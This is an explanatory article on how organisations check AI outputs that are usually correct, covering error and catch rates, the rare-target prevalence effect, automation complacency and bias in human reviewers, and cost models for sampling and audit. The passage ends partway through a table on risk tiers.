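# Quality control for AI outputs that are usually right: review, sampling, audit and training

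## What changes when most AI outputs are correct

Quality control means finding mistakes in a product before somebody relies on it. Hospitals, newspapers, law firms and factories all have routines for it, and in office work most of those routines consist of one competent person reading what another has written. Many organisations now apply the same routine to large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. The model drafts medical notes, legal briefs, computer code or summaries of company accounts, and a person reads each draft and approves or corrects it.

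AI drafts have become more accurate. On real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that 12.9% of claims by its older model GPT-4o were wrong, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5, released in August 2025. Stronger models have followed since. This accuracy improves the work but makes checking it harder. A reviewer who reads fifty correct drafts in a row gets no practice at finding errors and has little reason to look for them. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the number of errors falls, and it is hard to tell from the outside which change matters more.

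### Counting errors and escapes

An output here is whatever unit the reviewer handles, such as a note, an answer, a citation or a change to a program. The *error rate*, q, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. The *catch rate*, s, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker notices. The *escape rate*, q(1 − s), is the share of all outputs that are wrong and get past checking. A *false alarm* is a correct output that the checker marks as wrong.

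Suppose a firm's AI system produces 10,000 outputs in a year and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. One reviewer reads every output and catches 70% of the errors, so the firm corrects 70 and sends out 30, an escape rate of 0.3%. She also raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct outputs.

| | Reviewer marks it wrong | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

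Suppose 1% of AI outputs are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors but also objects to 1% of the correct outputs. At forty outputs a day, she sees an error about every two and a half days and notices one about every three and a half. Over 10,000 outputs, she objects to 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. More than half of her objections are therefore mistaken, because there are so many more correct outputs than wrong ones.

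Once someone has sorted out the false alarms, the firm knows of 70 errors, but it does not know about the other 30 and cannot work out from the 70 how many it missed. An error rate of 1% with a catch rate of 70% gives 70 caught errors and 30 missed, while an error rate of 7% with a catch rate of 10% gives 70 caught and 630 missed. If next year's count drops to 35, the AI system may have become twice as good (15 missed), or the reviewer may have become half as attentive (65 missed), so a falling count of corrections is weak evidence of either. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions with more AI-written material than they can review, expresses the same point in algebra: an institution observes and responds to only the errors it detects.

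### What ordinary review relied on

A senior colleague checking a junior's draft has several advantages that have little to do with the checking procedure. The draft usually contains enough errors to keep her attentive. She can slow down where she sees signs of carelessness, such as a clumsy paragraph or a column that does not add up. The author also works nearby, so she can ask where a figure came from and notice how confidently the author answers.

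Fluent AI text takes away most of the visible cues to quality. The best evidence is from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review. It measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. These findings are correlational, and complexity is only one part of what readers take for good writing. Still, a reviewer who checks less carefully when the prose sounds expert is relying on a cue that has stopped working and may now mislead.

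Questioning the author does not work well for AI outputs either. A reviewer can ask the model where a figure came from, but the reply is more generated text, which she also has to check. Naito adds that knowing the source of a statement normally helps a reader tell whether it is a measurement, a considered judgment or a guess. Without that information, the reviewer has to infer from the text alone what standard to apply, though nobody has measured how much work this adds. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with little insight into how the model reached its conclusion. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that when an AI tool in a regulated firm does not indicate how confident it is, the reviewer has no basis for checking only part of its output.

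Fabricated scientific references can get past expert reviewers who have only the old cues to go on. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The citations had plausible titles, and some had familiar authors' names or working links. Reviewers seem to have missed most of them because they didn't check, not because they examined them and were fooled. In a small survey of 30 reviewers in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

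### Kinds of error

Errors differ in what a checker has to do to find them, so a single catch rate can conceal a lot. (A reviewer may catch nearly all errors of one kind and almost none of another.)

Invented content is the best-known kind of error, largely because of court filings that cite nonexistent cases. It also occurs in medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a consultation. Two of the three recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible. In another consultation, where the patient's name was inaudible, the note supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Invented content is often easy to find once someone decides to look, because they can check whether it appears in the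 record.

A misdescribed real source is harder to catch than an invented one. The cited paper exists and the link works, but the paper does not support the claim. A catalogue search will not reveal the error, so somebody has to read the paper. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge this kind of error more common than outright invention, and reliable methods for detecting it are still in development.

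Omissions are hard to spot by reading the draft alone. Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded a prescription but no allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. A reviewer can reread such a note and find every sentence true. To find the omission, she has to start from the consultation and check what the note leaves out.

A number can also look correct but come from the wrong period. For example, a summary might give a company's revenue to the last decimal but copy it from last year's column. A text search would find the number in the right document, so only a check of the column heading would expose the error. The scribes made a related mistake about time when one note recorded a heart tracing as done that day, although the clinic had yet to arrange it.

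### How often AI outputs are wrong

The most detailed figures on medical notes come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write 450 notes from mock primary-care consultations, and had 50 doctors compare the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning a statement that the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant information that the note left out. The doctors classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major errors, which could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

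Asgari and colleagues stress, correctly, that a hallucination is more likely to do harm than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 major errors, compared with 84 for hallucinations, so a firm that checked only for invented content would have missed the larger group.

The unit of measurement matters even more than the kind of error, because doctors sign whole notes. Across 450 notes, those low percentages come to about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, of which about 0.8 are major errors. The average also covers very different set-ups. With the same model and 25 consultations each, one way of prompting produced one major hallucination and another produced 25. The study tested prompts from the team's own product on an old model. Its 1.47% hallucination rate is at the very bottom of the published range for medical summaries, which runs up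 to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies.

Fox and colleagues measured the share of notes with errors, using products that were on sale in the summer of 2026. Of 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one error that two AI models tried and failed to refute. The share was 43.4% for consultations from the collection that Asgari and colleagues also used. The study used recordings and written scenarios, not live patients, and the scribes had no patient record to draw on. Leaving out invented names and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the overall figure to 24.8%. The gap between 1.47% and 31.3% is not evidence that scribes got worse, because most of it could come from differences in what each team counted and how.

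The best measurement from live work again concerns references. Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to the main scholarly databases, and treated the rise in unmatched titles since language models arrived as the number invented by AI. By August 2025 this was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science and law. These are escape rates rather than error rates, because the papers' authors had already had a chance to check, and they cover all references, including those people found themselves.

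The same data give a catch rate for the next stage. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references got through arXiv's moderation, so moderators stopped about a fifth. Among preprints on the biology server bioRxiv that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the non-existent references remained after editing and peer review, a catch rate of roughly 15%. Neither process is meant for auditing reference lists, just as many firms' sign-off procedures are not meant for finding AI errors.

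### Why a low rate adds up

Small rates grow in two ways. One is within a document. If each sentence of a note has a 1.47% chance of a hallucination, and a note has 29 sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, assuming that errors fall independently. (They tend to cluster, so the true share is probably lower.)

Errors can also accumulate across documents. If a better model halves the error rate at the firm above to 0.5%, and the firm responds by tripling its use to 30,000 outputs, there will be 150 errors instead of 100. At the same catch rate, 45 will go uncaught instead of 30. The catch rate will probably fall unless the firm also triples its reviewers. Naito expects this pattern wherever volume grows faster than accuracy improves.

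Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, are the extreme case. The start-up Oumi tested 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found 91% of the answers correct after an upgrade in early 2026, up from 85% (The Decoder, *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*). Based on more than five trillion searches a year, the newspaper estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour (quoted in beSpacific, *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*). This assumes that nearly every search shows an AI answer and that real searches go wrong as often as Oumi's benchmark questions. Both assumptions are doubtful, and Google disputes the study. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would still be about five million wrong answers an hour.

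### Inspecting items and auditing the process

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, describes two hypothetical analysts who get the same AI-drafted brief with figures from three companies' filings. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Both hand in a brief that a person has reviewed. The only difference in the firm's records is that the second analyst looks more productive.

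Both analysts were supposed to do *inspection*, which means examining an item to correct any errors before it goes out. Telling the analysts apart requires an *audit*, in which someone else re-examines finished work to learn how well the process performs. In Lijo's version, an independent auditor checks the finished work for anything the task's owner would send back, without knowing how the worker produced it.

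Inspection corrected 70 errors for the firm with 10,000 outputs, but the firm doesn't know about the other 30. If an auditor then thoroughly checks a random 500 of the outputs that the reviewer passed, this *audit sample* will turn up one or two errors. That corrects very few mistakes, but it gives the firm its first direct evidence about its escape rate, though the estimate is rough because it rests on so few errors. A second sample, taken before review, estimates the error rate, and the two together give the catch rate. If 1% of outputs are wrong before review and 0.3% after it, the reviewer catches about 70% of errors. BCG, the consultancy, recommends a cruder form of this comparison. If testing led a company to expect 20% wrong answers and reviewers are flagging 5%, either the review is failing or the system has changed.

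The error rate an audit finds depends on how it defines an error. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model the same candidate errors under two instructions, and it confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict one and 79.0% under the lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one error. A firm therefore has to write down its standard and keep to it before it can compare its escape rate from one quarter to the next, or with a vendor's.

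Most of what an organisation can do about AI errors is try to inspect outputs better, by choosing which ones to read, laying out the review screen, adding a second checker and training the staff. Random samples and planted errors measure whether the inspection works. Planted errors are known mistakes that someone puts into the queue to see if the reviewer finds them. Measuring need not add much work. For a firm that already reads 10,000 outputs, re-reading 500 adds 5% to that number, though each will take longer because an auditor who skims can miss errors just as a reviewer can.

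## Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer who catches only 70% of errors may be tired. She may also have seen so few errors that she now objects only to glaring ones, or have stopped opening the source documents because the AI system has been right for months. Or she may have opened them, seen a conflict and gone with the AI anyway. Psychologists have studied each of these causes separately, mostly with radar displays, luggage images and flight simulators. The differences matter because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For instance, a break helps a tired reviewer, but it doesn't change how rarely she sees an error.

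### Attention over a long session

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and described it in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps, and had to respond when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

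It is probably the least important cause of missed AI errors. A double jump lasts a moment, so an observer whose attention has drifted loses it for good, whereas a wrong figure stays on the page until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. A tired reviewer can reread the paragraph. If she doesn't, the question is why she stopped so early, and the better evidence on that concerns how rare the errors are. (Usage varies: AHRQ applies "vigilance decrement" to clinicians who watch an AI system less closely because it rarely errs, which is a different effect.)

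### Searching for something rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. As people kept correctly answering "no tool", they answered faster, until they were giving up in less time than it takes on average to find one.

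In a second experiment, Wolfe and colleagues mixed common and rare targets in the same session. The volunteers missed 11% of the most common targets, 25% of the less common ones and 52% of the rarest. So frequent practice at finding one kind of error may not help with another. A reviewer who corrects an invented citation every day could still overlook a figure from the wrong year if she sees that error only every six months.

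Data from a luggage-screening game show a similar pattern. The psychologists Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs found that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items were in the rarer group.

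Fleck and Mitroff made an early challenge to this work in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people were seeing the rare targets but pressing the wrong key out of habit. Twenty observers each searched 1,400 images for tools, which appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of them. Half of the observers could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as they became rarer, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Many of the misses were therefore wrong key presses. Reviewers who approve many drafts in a row may click "approve" by habit in the same way.

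The slips don't account for all of the misses. When Wolfe's group offered a correction key in a harder task with X-ray images of luggage, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Reading a legal brief is also much slower than a task where people respond in under three seconds, so habitual keypresses should matter less. Fleck and Mitroff made this point about radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 experiment in which rarity had no significant effect on their accuracy. Later work has mostly found otherwise. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed much the same pattern as novices, and their own analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

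### A threshold that moves with the error rate

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates two reasons why a person might miss an error. Suppose that every output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs tend to arouse more than correct ones, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her *sensitivity* is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which she chooses to object. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

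The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Passing an output costs the probability that it is wrong times the cost of a miss. Objecting to it costs the probability that it is correct times the cost of a false alarm. She should object when passing is the more expensive choice. Rearranged with Bayes' rule, this means objecting when the evidence in front of her is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

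β = ((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad and half of all outputs are wrong, β is 1, and she should object to any output that looks more typical of errors than of correct work. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, β is 99, and she should pass even an output that looks fifty times more typical of errors, because correct work is so much more common that the output is still probably fine.

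A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold, but the threshold still moves with the error rate. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 70% of errors and raised false alarms on 1% of correct outputs. Under the usual assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for errors and one for correct outputs, those rates are ideal at a 1% error rate if a miss is about 7.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. The table keeps that ratio and her ability to tell errors from correct outputs fixed, and changes only the error rate.

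| Error rate | Best threshold (β) | Catch rate | False alarms, as a share of correct outputs | Escapes per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | 98% | 24% | 82 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 91% | 7% | 86 |
| 1% | 13 | 70% | 1% | 30 |
| 0.5% | 26 | 61% | 0.5% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 132 | 39% | 0.09% | 6 |

The reviewer's catch rate falls from 98% in the first row to 70% in the third, although she is just as skilled and conscientious. The lower rows matter more to a firm upgrading its AI system. If the new model halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, escapes fall from 30 to 19, not to the 15 that an unchanged catch rate would give. The better model still helps, but a firm that multiplies the vendor's new error rate by last year's miss rate will underestimate how many errors escape.

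Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people raised their threshold for reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Their sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported more extreme effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

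On this account, telling reviewers to be more careful shouldn't do much, because it changes neither the error rate nor the consequences they face for a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff warned their observers that targets would be rare, told them to resist answering "absent" automatically and announced before each set how common the targets would be. Without the correction key, those observers still missed 31% of the rarest targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to cure the effect, including forcing people to slow down. Only one, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also raised false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

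Motivation can still help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward. In 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reported that people's own interest in the task and feedback that exaggerated their mistakes both helped. These two effects fit the formula, in which a reviewer who minds a miss more, or who expects more errors, has a reason to lower her threshold. An email asking reviewers to stay alert probably won't make them mind misses more or expect more errors.

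One reason for caution in applying these findings to AI review is that office reviewers seldom hear about the errors they passed. The threshold shift was considerably larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Some studies of judging items one at a time found no shift without feedback, or the reverse, with people widening their idea of what counts as a target. Caruso and colleagues' average may therefore overstate the shift for office reviewers.

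A shift in the reviewer's threshold may not be the main reason rare errors are missed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to drifting attention. Someone whose mind has wandered isn't weighing misses against false alarms. But if she answers "nothing there" by default, she will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, so her results will look much like those of someone who has raised her threshold. Her measured sensitivity should also drop, though perhaps not by enough to notice. Some misses do come from a reasonable response to rarity, but nobody can yet say how many.

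### Checking a reliable system less

In the search experiments, people did all the searching themselves, but a reviewer of AI output checks work that a system has already done, and she usually has other tasks as well. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less because it has been reliable.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that such complacency harms performance. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they also had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some people, either high or low, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people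 with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the varying one.

When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore required competing work as well as a consistently reliable machine. A lawyer who reads AI drafts between client calls has that competing work. Someone employed only to check drafts would avoid it but would still have the problem of errors being rare. Consistent performance, which buyers of AI systems want, was also the condition under which people stopped noticing failures.

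In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with recommendations from an AI system of higher or lower quality. The recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on each application, accepted the AI's recommendation more often, and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse system. The pattern came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua explained it in economic terms, arguing that people put in less effort when the AI is better because their effort adds less.

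This effect is much stronger than the one a shifting threshold produces. In the table above, escapes keep falling as the error rate drops below 10%, whereas in this experiment a better AI system led to worse final decisions. It is only one experiment, and it is now mostly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and gave recruiters a recommendation about an applicant, not a piece of writing to check against its sources. It does show that a better AI system can make the combined result worse, which many organisations would not have thought to test for.

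### Following the system against the evidence

*Automation bias* means following an automated recommendation against other available evidence, or failing to act because the system raised no warning. The standard demonstration is an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students operated a simplified cockpit display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when gauges moved into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could make both kinds of mistake,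 and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, or 41%. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. These are *omission errors*, in which the system gives no alert and the person doesn't respond. On the six wrong instructions, students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times, or 65%, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. Skitka calls these *commission errors*.

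Reviewers of AI drafts can make both omission and commission errors. A doctor who signs a note without noticing that it leaves out the patient's allergies has made an omission error. An analyst makes a commission error by approving a revenue figure that contradicts the company's filing, despite having the filing open.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its instructions were 82% accurate, when both figures were 94%. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as something people do, as distinct from the trust they feel, and this experiment supports that distinction. A staff survey in which everyone claims to be sceptical of AI is therefore weak evidence that they check its work.

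### Is it irrational to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that much of what researchers call complacency may be a sensible way to divide attention. A supervisor with several instruments to watch should look most often at the ones that fail most often. If she looks at a very reliable one only once an hour, she will miss a brief failure between looks, but the miss doesn't prove that she should have looked more often. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often an ideal supervisor would have looked and show that the person looked less often.

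Wolfe regards giving up early on a rare target as adaptive behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept a language model's output without verifying it when a task demands more time and thought than they have.

The flight simulation of Parasuraman and colleagues fits the objection well, because its participants behaved as an ideal supervisor might. Those with nothing else to do watched the routine closely, and those with other work watched it more when its reliability kept changing.

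The evidence from Skitka's cockpit experiment is mixed. Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The averages imply that the aid gained them about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and lost them about six on the 12 where it didn't. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as grounds for alarm about modern cockpit design, but the students were right to rely on the aid if all mistakes were equally serious. If a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as any other, the aid did more harm than good. The difference could easily be that large in a real cockpit or a hospital.

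Two other results from the same experiment are harder to explain as good management of attention. If the students were checking the gauges less in order to concentrate on something else, they should have got better at something else, and the obvious candidate was the joystick task. They showed no significant improvement at it, and they rated the work as just as difficult as the students without an aid did. They also followed the aid against instruments that they knew to be accurate and could have checked at a glance. It is hard to see what they gained by not looking. (They were taking part for course credit, so perhaps the sensible amount of effort was low.)

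The objection is strongest when applied to the reviewer's own interests. Checking is tedious and takes her time, while a client or patient suffers most of the harm from a miss. An employer can make this worse by recording only speed, which made the careless analyst in Lijo's example look more productive. A threshold for checking that is rational for her can be far too high for the firm. In that case the fault lies largely with the incentives rather than the reviewer's character. But this defence only excuses checking less, not approving a figure when the document that contradicts it is already open on the screen, and the experiment suggests that people do that too.

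### Generative AI and the missing experiments

Research on generative AI has so far looked more at whether people choose to use it than at whether they notice its errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, for example, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 paid online participants ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

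People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, compared with 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. Seeing more errors made them only slightly less willing to rely on the tool. A drop in the success rate from 90% to 50% lowers the expected value of a 50-cent reward by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on how well the participants wrote their own instructions to the tool. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although the team had expected it to.

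If people adjust this weakly in ordinary work, a reviewer won't check much more after a model gets worse, even if she notices the change. These participants also had an easier job than she does, because the experiment showed them a summary of the tool's failures, whereas a reviewer learns only of the errors that she or somebody else finds. Ibrahim and colleagues add that reliance on language models is difficult to measure because an answer can be partly correct. The older experiments could count a gauge as missed or not missed, but a draft with nineteen sound paragraphs and one misleading one is harder to score that way.

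No experiment described here had people check generative AI with error rates as low as good systems now reach. Image-search experiments use lower rates than most, but Caruso and colleagues found that most of the rare-target conditions in those experiments were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. In Skitka's study the aid failed on 12% of events, counting both kinds of failure, and the lowest error rate that Anthis and colleagues used was 10%. The sessions were also short. Skitka's students flew for a little over an hour, and Fleck and Mitroff's observers searched for about 80 minutes. Most participants were students or paid volunteers, who had no client to lose and had not spent months using the same system.

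The shortage has a practical cause. To measure a catch rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points, an experimenter needs about 80 errors. At an error rate of 1%, that means 8,000 outputs. A reviewer who handles 40 a day would need 200 working days to check them all. Splitting the outputs among many people shortens the experiment, but each person then sees only a few errors and has little time to become complacent. Adding more errors also shortens it, but the experiment then no longer tests how well reviewers catch rare ones.

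## Deciding which outputs to check and how thoroughly

A firm with thousands of AI outputs a year can't check each one as closely as it would a single important document, so it has to decide which outputs someone should check and for how long. Lijo, who described the two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, treats this as a trade between minutes spent checking now and minutes spent dealing with a missed error later.

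### How long to check one output

Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q, and a reviewer searches it for V minutes. If there is an error, her chance of finding it is

s = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, she has a 63% chance after five minutes, 86% after ten and 95% after fifteen. The formula comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search, and describes somebody who looks steadily without any better idea of where the target is.

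An error that she finds costs R minutes to repair. One that she misses costs c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. The expected cost of the draft, in minutes, is therefore

V + q × (s × R + (1 − s) × c)

Checking is most productive at the start, when each minute of it removes q(c − R)/κ minutes of expected cost. If that is less than one minute, she shouldn't start. This gives the *break-even error rate*, below which checking an output costs more than it saves:

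q† = κ/(c − R)

Above the break-even rate, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where ln is the natural logarithm.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, the time it takes to sort out a missed error. The break-even error rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer should check each one for 5 × ln(5.9), or about 8.9 minutes. She then catches 83% of the errors, and the expected time spent on checking and dealing with errors is 14.4 minutes per draft, compared with 30 if nobody checks. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

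| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Escape rate | Expected cost per draft (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 0.85% | 22.8 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% | 14.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 9.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 |

The escape rate is the same in the first four rows, although the AI system in the first row makes twenty times as many errors as the one in the fourth. The reviewer stops when the chance that an error remains in the draft is too low to justify another minute of checking. That threshold is always 0.85%, so a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner", as Lijo puts it, until its error rate falls below break-even.

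Faster checking does reduce the share of errors that escape. If the firm halves κ to 2.5 minutes, for instance by linking each figure to its source, the escape rate halves to 0.42%. The best checking time at a 5% error rate also falls, from 8.9 minutes to 6.2.

The signal detection analysis predicted instead that escapes keep falling as the error rate drops below 10%. In that analysis the reviewer changed only her threshold for objecting, whereas here she changes how long she looks. Real reviewers probably do some of both, and nobody has tested whether their escape rate stays flat as the AI improves.

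### The cost of trusting the system too much

A reviewer can only act on the error rate she believes in. Suppose she thinks the system is m times more reliable than it is. She then checks each draft for κ × ln m fewer minutes, and m times as many errors escape. The extra escapes cost κ(m − 1) minutes per draft, so the net loss is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating the error rate is much safer than underestimating it. If 10% of drafts are wrong but a reviewer believes that 1% are, she spends 0.8 minutes on each draft when she should spend 12.3, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. She saves about 12 minutes of review per draft, but dealing with the extra errors leaves the firm 33.5 minutes per draft worse off overall. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per draft.

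Small misjudgments hardly matter, though. Believing the system twice as reliable as it is costs 1.5 minutes per draft, so a firm can work with a rough estimate of its error rate as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of ten. (The formula applies only while the reviewer still checks something. At a 5% error rate, somebody who trusts the system ten times too much doesn't check at all, and the loss is 15.6 minutes.)

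Correcting people's beliefs may not be enough, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

### Where the model breaks down

The formulas allow for at most one error per draft, and they leave out false alarms and faulty corrections. GPT-4's medical notes contained about four errors each, counting omissions, and a reviewer who finds one error may well find others nearby. For documents like these, it makes more sense to apply the formulas to one serious kind of error at a time, with a separate κ for each.

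The exponential search is also a simplification, because it never finishes, whereas a reviewer who has compared all nine figures in a brief with the filings has nothing left to compare. Omissions pose the reverse problem, since rereading the draft may never reveal them. When Lijo tried other detection curves, in which searching becomes more or less productive over time, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, the escape rate is even slightly higher for a better system, at 0.84% when the error rate is 2% compared with 0.60% when it is 30%. The conclusion about over-trust holds for any detection curve. A reviewer who overrates the system never checks longer than she should, and never lets through fewer errors than she would if she rated it accurately.

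The assumption I would worry about most, if I ran such a firm, is not mathematical at all.

The break-even calculation assumes that the reviewer treats the whole loss from a missed error as her own. Suppose that only a tenth of that loss, 60 minutes, falls on her. Her personal break-even error rate is then 5/50, or 10%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, she is better off not checking, and 5% of drafts go out with an error when 0.85% would have been best for the firm.

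*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the worker's interest and the institution's separately for this reason. Better AI can widen the gap between them. Naito cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep a supervisor vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists some unattractive alternatives: delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Auditing finished work and holding reviewers accountable for the results seems better than choosing a less reliable system, because the person who decides how carefully to check then bears some of the consequences.

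### Sorting outputs by what a mistake would cost

Few firms will calculate a checking time for every document. It is more practical to sort outputs into risk tiers, each with a set level of checking based on the loss a mistake would cause. In the next table, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and the error rate is 5%. Only the loss from an escaped error varies.

| Cost of an escaped error | Break-even error rate | Best checking time |
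|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | none |
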